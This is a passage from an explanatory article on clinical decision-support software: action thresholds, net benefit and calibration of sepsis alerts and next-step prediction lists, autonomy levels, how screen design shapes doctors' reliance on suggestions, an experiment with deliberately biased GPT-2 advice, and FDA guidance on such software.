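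A list also has a first item even when nothing on it is worth doing. The order depends on how finely the coding system divides treatments. Say doctors put in a balloon pump for 25% of similar patients, a stent in one artery for 20%, and stents in two arteries for another 20%. The pump comes first, although 40% of the patients get at least one stent. TS4NAP uses full procedure codes, so it can split a common treatment in this way.

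### How likely is likely enough

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the standard answer in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975). Let p be the probability that a patient has the condition that a treatment is for. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the condition, compared with not treating, and let H be the harm of treating a patient who doesn't. Both have to be in the same unit, such as days of healthy life. The expected gain from treating is then

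pB − (1 − p)H

which is positive when

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If treating a healthy patient does as much harm as treating a sick one does good, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%.

A woman has a fever three days after bowel surgery. She may have a pocket of infected fluid in her abdomen, which would call for another operation, or she may have pneumonia. The numbers below are invented, and the list orders the options by probability.

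| Option | Probability of the condition | Benefit if present | Harm if absent | Action threshold | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operate again now | 40% | 1 | 3 | 75% | −1.40 |
| 2. Start an antibiotic for pneumonia | 25% | 4 | 1 | 20% | +0.25 |

Operating now has little benefit because the surgeon can still operate tomorrow, once a scan has shown whether there is any fluid. Opening the abdomen unnecessarily does a lot of harm. So the doctor should take the second option, even though operating now is ranked first.

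Thresholds also differ between patients. If the woman has had a severe reaction to this antibiotic, the harm might be 16 instead of 1, which raises the threshold from 20% to 80%. Her chance of pneumonia is still 25%, so the antibiotic is now a bad idea even though the model's estimate is correct.

Many suggested next steps are tests, which need a slightly different calculation. A test is worthwhile only if its result might change what the doctor does. Pauker and Kassirer dealt with this in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980). Suppose a quick test detects 90% of pneumonias, is falsely positive in 10% of patients without pneumonia, and costs 0.05 in delay and discomfort. If the doctor gives the antibiotic only after a positive result, the expected gain (before any allergy) is

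0.9 × 4p − 0.1 × 1 × (1 − p) − 0.05.

Testing first is better than doing nothing when the probability of pneumonia is above about 4%, and better than giving the antibiotic immediately until that probability reaches about 65%. The table applies when no such test is available. If one is, a 25% chance of pneumonia is a reason to test first. An option can therefore have two thresholds, and both can change when another option is added.

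### Net benefit, worked on a sepsis alert

Hospitals have little experience with next-step lists but a lot with a related tool, the sepsis score. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a cut-off the hospital has chosen. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025, and that more than 100 organizations still used the first.

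*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. The model ran silently, with no alerts to staff. The test used a cut-off of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Tuttle and colleagues point out that the scores are not absolute probabilities, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% risk. The cut-off caught 650 of the 1,049 cases of sepsis and flagged roughly 3,830 stays without sepsis. Only 14.5% of the flagged stays had sepsis (the positive predictive value).

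Whether that is good enough depends on what staff do when the alert appears. Net benefit makes this explicit. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). For an action threshold t, it is

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t / (1 − t).

The factor t / (1 − t) equals H / B, so it converts false alarms into the same unit as caught cases. At a threshold of 5%, for example, 19 false alarms cancel out one caught case. Applied to the counts from Tuttle and colleagues, the formula gives these results, in caught cases per 1,000 stays:

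| Action threshold | False alarms that cancel one caught case | Respond to the alerts | Respond to every patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 17.9 | 13.1 |
| 5% | 19 | 14.0 | −18.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 7.0 | −74.6 |
| 20% | 4 | −9.6 | −209.0 |

Ignoring every patient scores zero. With the cut-off fixed, responding to alerts scores higher exactly when their positive predictive value is above the action threshold, the chance of sepsis needed to justify the response. If the response is a nurse's quick look at the patient, a threshold of 5% may be reasonable, and the alert is worth having. If the response is burdensome enough to need a 20% chance of sepsis, the hospital would do better to ignore the alerts.

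A decision curve plots such results over a range of thresholds. The model's cut-off usually moves with the threshold, so that staff act at a predicted risk of 5% when the action threshold is 5%. A badly calibrated model can do poorly on this test even if it ranks patients well, because it flags too many or too few. The table keeps the cut-off at 25 because the score is not a probability, and a curve that treats it as one would make no sense.

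### What counts as one alert

Monnerat, the source of the 2.4% figure for a sepsis model, doesn't name the model or say what counted as one alert. How alerts are counted matters a great deal, as the published results for Epic's two versions show.

Wong and colleagues studied the second version across 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, using the cut-off at each system that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Two studies at the University of Michigan had tested the first version at a cut-off of 6. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 38,455 hospital stays, and *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covered 77,582.

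| Study | Version | How the researchers counted | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* | 1 | Per stay | 12% |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Per stay, all scores until discharge | 16% |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Per stay, only scores before sepsis began | 8% |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Per stay, only scores before sepsis or any sign of treatment | 5% |
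| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Per encounter | 13% to 26% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Per score, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% to 4% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Per stay | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2 | Per score, sepsis within 8 hours | About 4% |

So a figure near 2.4% is unremarkable if each score counts separately and sepsis has to follow within a few hours. A figure for whole stays will usually be several times higher. Both can be correct because they measure different things. The figure per stay is relevant if staff check a patient once, after the first alert. If they have to respond each time the score is high, the figure per score is closer to their experience. This difference matters when applying a 5% threshold, since the alert that passed at 14.5% would fail at 4%.

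Tuttle and colleagues also found that discrimination fell from an AUROC of 0.86 per stay to 0.62 per score. They argue that the per-stay figure is biased upwards because it leaves out early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis, and because patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for a false alarm. Many hospitals silence the alert for some hours after it fires. When they simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered.

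The results from Kamran and colleagues are more relevant to next-step prediction. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and in about 85% of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis. A score that rises because a doctor has ordered antibiotics gives the doctor no new information. When the researchers kept only the scores from before any sign of treatment, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The net benefit table above counts every caught case as a gain, so it overstates the benefit when the doctor had already noticed the sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the alert picked out only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

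### A cut-off does not travel

The four systems that Wong and colleagues studied had each tuned the model on their own past patients, but the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have missed more cases than it expected. A cut-off that works in one hospital therefore can't simply be reused in another. This doesn't prove that the model was badly calibrated, since even a perfect model would need different cut-offs for hospitals with different patients.

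The same data show that better discrimination does not always make a model's flags more useful. The model discriminated best at MetroHealth, with an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.85 in Oregon, but 26% of flagged encounters in Oregon involved sepsis, compared with 20% at MetroHealth. Sepsis was over three times as common in the Oregon encounters, so there were more true cases to flag.

Epic's defence against the first Michigan study was partly about thresholds. The researchers had calculated that staff would have to re-evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports Epic's reply that the study had set a low cut-off, which produces more false positives. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports the company's view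 that a low cut-off suits a rapid response team and a higher one attending physicians and nurses.

That is correct but incomplete. A team whose job is to check on patients loses little from a false alarm, so H is small. A higher cut-off can also increase the share of alerts that are correct. In Epic's own early figures, reported in CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019), the positive predictive value is 16% at a cut-off of 4% and 50% at a cut-off of 40%. But a higher cut-off also misses more patients, and the Michigan researchers found that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases even at a cut-off of 6. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that in two emergency departments in Houston, the same cut-off caught only 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. Changing the cut-off exchanges false alarms for missed cases, but it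 can't make up for poor discrimination.

Some of the disagreement concerned what counts as sepsis, which must be defined exactly before a predicted probability of it is meaningful. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's definition was based only on billing codes and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The definition still matters for newer models. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one locally trained model on 198,494 encounters and found that its positive predictive value varied with the definition.

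Even an alert that is usually wrong, and so has a low positive predictive value, can do more good than harm if checking a patient takes little effort and early treatment saves lives. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports a mortality of 1.21% after clinicians could see a sepsis model's scores, compared with an expected 1.82% without the model. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected. The expected figures come from models trained on earlier patients, so other changes at the hospital could explain part of the difference.

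### TS4NAP's two rankings

TS4NAP's scores are harder to interpret than a sepsis score, which at least refers to a defined event, because the paper describes two ways of calculating them. In the text, the program adds up the similarities of all the retrieved cases that had a given next step, but in the pseudocode it keeps only the most similar case for each step.

Suppose the program retrieves four past patients. The one most similar to the current patient (similarity 0.90) had step X next. The other three (similarities 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55) had step Y.

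| | Step X | Step Y | First on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of similarities (text) | 0.90 | 1.75 | Y |
| Best single match (pseudocode) | 0.90 | 0.60 | X |
| Share of the summed similarity | 34% | 66% | Y |
| Share of the four cases | 25% | 75% | Y |

Both rules are defensible. The best-match rule relies on the one patient who closely resembles the current one, while the sum gives weight to the number of matching patients. But the same evidence can put either X or Y first, depending on the rule, and the screen would not show the doctor that the order depended on this choice.

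The sum also depends on the scale of the similarities. It counts a case at 0.90 as exactly one and a half cases at 0.60, and nothing in the coding tree justifies this. Cubing every similarity before adding would keep the past patients in the same order, but X would score 0.73 and Y about 0.60, so X would move to the top. The best-match rule doesn't have this problem, because cubing can't change which case is closest.

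Three of the four cases, or 75%, had Y, so the 66% is nine points too low even as a description of those four patients, and it shouldn't be read as the probability that Y comes next. The 75% would also be a poor estimate of that probability, because four cases are far too few. The 0.90 measures how close two patients' codes are, not how likely X is, and it partly depends on the penalty for codes in different positions. A gentler penalty would raise many of the similarities without changing any patient's chance of having X.

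The published results cannot show which ranking is better, because the 74% average similarity does not depend on the order of the five suggestions.

### A calibrated forecast of the wrong event

Even if Kuhn and colleagues turned these scores into perfectly calibrated probabilities, they would measure how often doctors take each step, not the chance that the patient benefits, which is what the action threshold applies to.

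Suppose the program gives each of 100 patients with a cough a 60% probability of being prescribed an antibiotic. Doctors do prescribe one for 60 of them, so the program is perfectly calibrated. But suppose only 10 of the 100 have a bacterial infection that the drug would help, and the action threshold is a 20% chance of benefit. A doctor who compares the program's 60% with that threshold will prescribe, even though the actual chance of benefit, 10%, is too low to justify it.

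Comparing a next-step probability with the threshold also weighs harm against benefit twice, because the doctors whose decisions trained the model had already weighed them. Suppose surgeons operated again on 40 of 100 patients with a fever after bowel surgery. They presumably operated when they thought infected fluid was likely enough to justify it, so the 40% already reflects their caution. A doctor who compares that 40% with a threshold of 75% applies the same caution again.

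The 40% could also have come about in different ways. Perhaps a scan showed fluid in 40 of the 100 patients and the surgeons operated on exactly those. Then a doctor who has seen the scan should disregard the 40%, because this patient's chance of benefiting is either very high or very low. Or perhaps all 100 patients looked alike and the surgeons disagreed about what to do, in which case the 40% measures their disagreement. A model without access to the scans would be equally well calibrated in both cases.

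Recalibrating a forecast of orders makes it more accurate, but does not produce the probability that the threshold formula requires. To get that probability, developers would have to predict something other than orders, such as a reviewer's judgment of need or the difference in outcome between two treatments.

### Repairing the probabilities

Calibrated forecasts of practice are still useful. Bed managers need them, and a doctor who knows that colleagues take a certain step 30% of the time is better informed than one who knows only that it ranks second. Several methods can improve calibration without retraining the model, but they all need cases that the model was not trained on.

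**Temperature scaling** is the simplest. A neural network first gives each possible next step a raw score z, and then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number T before the conversion:

probability of step k = exp(z_k / T) ÷ Σ exp(z_j / T)

Bakumenko and colleagues note that neural networks are often overconfident. A T above 1 counters this by pulling the probabilities closer together. For example, raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 give 84%, 11% and 4% with T = 1, but 63%, 23% and 14% with T = 2. The developer chooses the T that best fits the held-out cases. Each patient's list keeps its order, so the method can't correct a bad ranking. A single T also can't correct a model that overstates the chance of surgery and understates the chance of a blood test.

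Isotonic regression is more flexible. It sorts the held-out cases by score and finds the step function that best fits the observed frequencies without ever decreasing. Suppose four equal groups, from lowest to highest score, have the event 10%, 30%, 20% and 50% of the time. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method merges them, and the corrected probabilities are 10%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The method assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability of the event. But it needs more data, and with few cases the steps mostly reflect random variation. It could work for TS4NAP, whose scores aren't probabilities, because it doesn't require them to be.

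A hospital that buys a finished model can recalibrate it locally, commonly by fitting a straight line between the model's log-odds and the observed log-odds. The line's intercept shows whether predictions are too high or too low overall, and its slope shows whether they are too extreme. If a procedure is rarer at the new hospital, changing the intercept might halve all the odds, so that a predicted 60% becomes 43% and 20% becomes 11%. The correction stays accurate only while local practice stays the same, so it will become less accurate if the list itself changes what doctors order.

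Models that simulate a patient's future, such as Epic's Curiosity, have a further source of error because they can run only a limited number of simulations. With 100 simulations, a risk that the model would put at 10% if it could run unlimited simulations can easily come out anywhere from 4% to 16%. If the threshold for acting is 10%, chance alone can put the estimate above or below it. Running more simulations reduces this noise but doesn't correct errors in the model itself.

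### Checks for each activity and group

Good calibration on average can hide large errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives everyone a 30% chance of an event that occurs in 40% of men and 20% of women. With equal numbers of men and women, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though the model is wrong by ten percentage points for every patient.

In the sepsis data, the same score meant different things in different age groups. Tuttle and colleagues found that alerts at the cut-off of 25 were correct 22.9% of the time in patients under 34 and 13.7% of the time in patients over 69. The alerts caught 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group and 67% in the older group. A hospital that used one cut-off for everyone would therefore be making a different trade-off between false alerts and missed sepsis in each group, without having chosen to.

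Bakumenko and colleagues recommend checking performance in each relevant subgroup before clinical testing, and asking clinicians which subgroups matter. They also suggest training a model on older data and testing it on recent data, or training it at one hospital and testing it at another. The developer of a next-step model should also check each activity separately, because a model can be well calibrated for blood tests but badly for bypass surgery.

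The number of patients limits which procedures developers can check this way. It takes about 320 cases to measure a frequency near 30% to within five percentage points. TS4NAP's largest log, for sepsis, has 3,361 stays but 1,742 different procedures, so most procedures are far too rare to check individually. Developers can group related procedures, but then they learn only whether the predictions are right on average across the group.

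### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction takes another approach. Instead of correcting the probabilities, it returns a set of next steps that will contain the real one with a chosen frequency, say 90%. The set is built like this:

1. Set aside past cases that the model has not trained on, for instance 99 of them.
2. For each case, calculate how badly the model missed, as 1 minus the probability it gave to the step that really came next.
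3. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th. (In general, for n cases and an allowed error rate α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.)
4. For a new patient, include every step whose own result, 1 minus its probability, is no larger than that value.

If the 90th value is 0.85, the set contains every step that the model gives a probability of at least 15%. A knee patient might get a set of one step, and a sepsis patient might get four. The method needs only a score that ranks the candidates, so it would also work with TS4NAP's similarities. The length of the list would then depend on the patient, whereas TS4NAP returns up to five suggestions for everyone.

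The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong, although a bad model produces larger sets. But it requires the new patient to come from the same population as the earlier cases, and a new guideline or a different mix of patients can break that condition.

The coverage guarantee also holds only on average. A hospital could have 98% coverage for knee patients and 60% for the most complicated patients and still reach 90% overall. Developers can build separate sets for each group, but then they again have too few cases. For patients with long and unusual histories, a set that achieves 90% coverage may contain thirty procedures, which is too many for a doctor to use on a ward round.

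A prediction set has no action threshold either. In the example of the woman with a fever after bowel surgery, the set would include both the operation and the antibiotic, because 40% and 25% are both above 15%. The doctor could not tell from the set that the woman should have the antibiotic and not the operation.

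## How a suggestion comes to be treated as an instruction

The prediction that the man with the heart attack will get a stent can reach his doctor in several forms. The screen might show that 60% of patients with similar codes had a stent next, or it might display "consider a stent". The software might prepare a stent order that lacks only his signature, or book the catheter laboratory and notify him afterwards. The model and its evidence are the same in every case, but as the software does more, the doctor has less to decide and needs more effort to do something else.

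### Who releases the action

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy for clinical software. The examples here are invented.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | "60% of patients with similar codes had a stent next" |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | "Consider a stent" |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | A complete stent order that takes effect when the doctor signs it |
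| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software orders the usual blood tests before a stent, under rules the hospital approved in advance |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software manages the patient's drugs after the stent and changes the plan as results arrive |

Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary. At A2, the software has prepared an action that can be carried out, so a person must give explicit, informed authorization for each case before it proceeds. The line between A2 and A3 is the delegation boundary. At A3, the software may act without anyone approving the case at the time.

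A level applies to one task and action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. A next-step model might be at A0 on the bed manager's screen and at A2 where doctors place orders. The boundary between levels can be easy to miss. Oracle Health's ranker returns entries from the hospital's order catalogue, which can specify a dose and a route. If one click turns such an entry into an order awaiting signature, the software has arguably reached A2, even though the screen looks like search results.

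Other frameworks put more weight on delegation. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats its Level 3, where AI moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks, as the critical transition. The earlier boundary matters more for next-step lists, because a doctor still signs the order. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human oversight is most meaningful before a serious or irreversible action, and much less meaningful as "a nominal final review", which signing a prepared order can easily become.

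The gradient is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say independent researchers still have to find out whether people agree on how to classify a system and whether doing so affects care. It is also limited here because the level depends on who has the authority to carry out the action and whether a person authorizes each case. How strongly the software influences the decision is part of the description but doesn't set the level. If every doctor in a hospital obeys "consider a stent" without questioning it, the software is still at A1.

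### What makes a suggestion hard to refuse

Several features of a screen, and of the hospital around it, can lead doctors to treat advice more like an instruction. Imperative wording is the most obvious, and a good experiment, described below, has tested its effect. The others make one choice easier or safer for the doctor than the rest.

When the software shows a single option, the doctor has to think of the alternatives without help. The experts who told Kuhn and colleagues that they would consider three to five suggestions were in effect asking for a comparison. But a list only helps if the other options are plausible. Listing four implausible procedures below a stent helps the doctor about as much as suggesting the stent alone. Even a list of plausible procedures leaves out the option of waiting until morning.

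A list of predicted next steps also has to put one of them first. A doctor with only a minute to read it may never reach the fourth item, and may reasonably assume that whoever designed the list put the best option at the top. Developers could remove this implied advice by listing the steps alphabetically or grouping them into tests, drugs and procedures, but the list would then be slower to use when the model's top prediction is right.

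A preselected default goes further, since the doctor gets the suggested action by doing nothing. Defaults can greatly change what doctors prescribe. In 2016, Mitesh Patel and colleagues reported that the share of prescriptions for generics at the University of Pennsylvania's health system rose from about 75% to 98% after it made generics the default and had doctors tick a box if they wanted the brand. This was a good default, because a generic is usually just as effective and much cheaper, and most doctors probably had no strong preference. Doctors are more likely to resist a default that is plainly wrong for the patient. A wrong default is more worrying when the doctor is unsure or busy and the error takes some thought to notice.

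Prepared orders have the same problem, with more details to check. A doctor who writes an order from scratch has to choose the drug, dose, route and timing, and any of those choices may remind the doctor that the patient has kidney disease. Signing a prepared order only requires the doctor to find nothing wrong with it. Signing in batches makes this worse. Suppose the software prepares ten orders, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a doctor who approves the whole batch with one click has about a 40% chance of signing at least one bad order.

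There is still a good case for prepared orders, since clinicians spend much of their attention on repetitive computer work. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) proposes an "AI Resident" that prepares low-risk, routine packages of work for a clinician to review, with links to its sources. The design deliberately slows the clinician down at high-risk steps. This fits the reasoning about action thresholds. An unnecessary blood count does little harm, so the hospital can make it easy to order. An unnecessary stent can do a lot of harm, so the doctor should have to stop and choose it.

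Many hospitals that use alerts ask doctors to give a reason when they override one. These reasons can help reveal faults, such as software that keeps suggesting a drug for patients who are allergic to it. But if accepting a suggestion takes one click and refusing it takes 20 seconds of typing, a doctor who refuses 30 suggestions in a day spends ten minutes on explanations. The doctor may start to accept harmless but pointless tests to save time, and the next version of the model will be trained to predict those orders. A hospital could reduce the pressure to accept by making the reason optional, or by occasionally asking for a reason when a doctor accepts.

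A written refusal is also a record that someone can use against the doctor later. Suppose that a wrong choice harms the patient equally whether the mistake was to follow the suggestion or to reject it. Let p be the probability, in the doctor's judgment, that the suggestion is right. A doctor who cares only about the patient follows it when p is above 50%. Now suppose nobody blames the doctor for following bad advice, but the blame for wrongly rejecting good advice weighs as much with the doctor as the harm to the patient. Following then looks better when

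(1 − p) × 1 < p × 2,

which means when p is above one third. The doctor will follow some advice that is probably wrong. If the hospital instead blames doctors only for following bad advice, the threshold moves to two thirds, and they will reject some advice that is probably right. Blame can therefore produce overreliance or underreliance, even in a doctor whose medical judgment is perfectly sound.

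People still disagree about who should answer for a bad outcome. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest association of American physicians, set out its views on how to divide responsibility for AI-related decisions, actions and failures. A hospital can tell its doctors before that debate ends that a well-reasoned refusal to follow a recommendation will not count against them.

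### An experiment on wording

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether people follow a model's output less when it describes a risk than when it tells them what to do. Between May and December 2021, they recruited 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals and 516 non-experts for an online experiment.

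Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race (Caucasian or African-American) and whether the summary identified him as Muslim, so the man in a given emergency could differ between participants.

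They divided the participants into five groups. One group had no AI advice. The other four saw the output of a language model, GPT-2, which was either biased or unbiased and which either gave a recommendation or raised a flag:

- In the biased version, the model was much more likely to suggest the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. Adam and colleagues produced this bias by training it further on only 2,000 short example sentences.
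- In the prescriptive groups, the message was worded along the lines of "our model thinks you should call for police help".
- In the descriptive groups, the same output appeared as "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". If the model favoured medical help, no flag appeared.

The results for clinicians are odds ratios. The first two rows show how the man's identity affected the odds of calling the police, and the third shows how a suggestion or flag from the model affected those odds.

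| Clinicians' odds of calling the police | No AI | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African-American vs. Caucasian man | 0.84 | 0.72 | **1.54** | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Muslim vs. religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 0.98 | **1.49** | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Model suggested police vs. did not | | **2.74** | **2.82** | **1.57** | 0.87 |

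An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and bold figures are statistically significant. In the third row, if a clinician would send the police to a caller 30% of the time without a suggestion to do so, an odds ratio of 2.82 raises this to 55%, 1.57 raises it to 40%, and 0.87 lowers it to 27%.

Clinicians who saw no advice showed no detectable bias. Those who read biased recommendations called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but those who saw the same biased output as flags did not detectably follow it. Expertise gave little protection, since non-experts also became biased when they read recommendations (1.55 for African-American men and 1.72 for Muslim men) but not when they saw flags (1.02 and 0.83).

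The result is striking because the flag implied the same action as the recommendation. Participants already knew that a risk of violence was the reason to call the police, but the flag left them to draw that conclusion themselves. This seems to have been enough to make many of them consider whether it was right.

The evidence on adherence is stronger than the evidence on bias. Going by the published confidence intervals, the difference between 2.82 and 0.87 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be, since the interval around 1.12 runs from 0.76 to 1.65. For Muslim men, the difference between 1.49 and 0.79 is more convincing. Flags clearly reduced clinicians' adherence to the model, but the evidence is too weak to say that they eliminated the racial disparity.

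The two formats differed in how often they showed a message, as well as in wording. Participants in the prescriptive groups received a recommendation on every call, for either the police or medical help, while those in the descriptive groups saw a flag on some calls and nothing on the rest. Explicit advice to send medical help may have lowered the number of police calls, which would widen the gap between the two kinds of advice and raise the odds ratio. Displaying "our model found no sign of violence" on unflagged calls would have separated the effect of the wording from the effect of showing no message.

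The weaker influence of flags is a drawback when the model is good. With the unbiased model, the odds ratio for clinicians was 1.57 with flags and 2.74 with recommendations. Non-experts did not detectably respond to the unbiased model's flags (1.18, not significant). Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones because the biased model called for the police unreasonably often. If that is right, flags helped clinicians tell a good model from a bad one, which appropriate reliance requires. But the experiment measured how often participants called the police, not whether they were right to, so it can't show how many good suggestions clinicians ignored because the model presented them as flags.

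The experiment also differed from work on a hospital ward, since participants sat at a computer with no patient in front of them and no risk of a lawsuit. Choosing between an ambulance and the police is not strictly a medical decision, although Adam and colleagues compare it to deciding whether to use restraints or call a hospital guard. The summaries stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made participants more careful to avoid bias, so the researchers can't exclude a hidden bias in the group without AI. The difference in adherence remains despite these limitations, but the odds ratios should not be applied to decisions about stents.

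### Can a next-step list be worded as a flag?

A sepsis score is easy to present in the descriptive format. The screen can report a high risk of sepsis and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor. A next-step prediction is harder to present this way because it predicts an action. Adam and colleagues note that many medical models predict an intervention, such as putting a patient on a ventilator or giving fluids, and they regard these as similar to their prescriptive groups, since the model "recommends a specific action".

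Like Kuhn and colleagues, Adam and colleagues treat a prediction as a recommendation, and a busy doctor may well read a list of predicted next steps the same way. If the screen shows only "1. Stent", the doctor sees an action and no reason for it, even though the entry isn't worded as an instruction.

The screen could instead describe what happened to other patients, for example "Of 40 patients with similar codes, 24 had a stent next", and add how many had no further procedure. A doctor who reads this has to ask whether those patients resemble this one, much as Adam's participants had to ask whether a flagged caller really needed the police. This design seems sensible, but the hotline experiment is only indirect evidence for it. "Most doctors did this" may also be persuasive, because it suggests that a doctor who does something else is departing from what colleagues usually do.

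### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

Labeling advice as "AI-generated" may not be enough to make doctors cautious. In a randomized study described in *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from a human specialist. They also adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from AI or from a specialist.

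Doctors who adopt advice equally often, whatever its labelled source, are not necessarily overrelying on it. If a consultation note explains its reasoning, a doctor can judge that reasoning regardless of who wrote it, and may be right to ignore the label. A ranked list gives the doctor no reasoning to judge, so its source matters a great deal. A specialist who suggests a stent has presumably looked at the angiogram, while TS4NAP uses only codes.

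The study's result applies only to the label "AI-generated", which identifies the source of the list. A label such as "Forecast of usual practice, not an assessment of this patient" would explain what the list means, which is what next-step lists mislead doctors about. The study leaves open whether that label would work better.

### Where American law draws the line

American law treats some clinical software as a medical device, which brings it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support that meets four conditions. In simplified form, the software must:

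1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing;
2. display or analyse medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline;
3. support a health professional's decisions or provide recommendations about care;
4. let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on it.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued on 6 January. It is guidance, so it does not bind anyone.

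Under the third condition, software may "enhance, inform and/or influence" a decision but must not replace or direct the professional's judgment. The FDA says a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" does not meet this condition. A list of options can meet it, even if the software ranks them by priority. The guidance explicitly includes lists of "next-step options for consideration", for example after a procedure. One of its examples is software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids.

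A ranked list of next steps can therefore meet the third condition. But the FDA distinguishes an option from a directive by what the software is intended to do, while the pressures described above depend on how people use it. Clinicians might weigh the same five options in one hospital and treat them as orders in another, where the first option is preselected and declining it requires a written explanation.

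According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Cooley, the FDA's 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one recommendation to avoid enforcement of its device rules. The FDA now does not intend to enforce those rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. Its examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider.

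A reasonable argument for the change is that the old rule gave developers a reason to pad a list with options no competent doctor would choose, which doesn't protect patients. But the new rule depends on someone having established that only one option is appropriate, which a next-step model can't do. A developer who showed only the stent because 95% of similar patients had one would be confusing common care with appropriate care, and the regulator would now permit it.

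#### Time to review, and something to review

The FDA now discusses automation bias under the fourth condition. It describes two kinds of error, following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared, and says the bias increases in urgent situations because there is too little time to consider other information. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision therefore fails the condition. Under the guidance, a tool that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain can avoid enforcement, but one that does the same for acute back pain after an injury remains a device. Likewise, a tool that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk can avoid enforcement, but not if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours.

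By this standard, a list that helps a doctor decide within minutes whether to open a blocked heart artery would be a device, though a list for a stable patient's follow-up might not be.

Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aerospace institute. The complaint about the citation is fair, but relying on one source doesn't make the concern wrong. The clinicians in Adam and colleagues' study followed biased recommendations even though they faced no real emergency. Their results suggest that having time to think is not enough protection, and that the FDA's focus on urgency may miss some of the risk.

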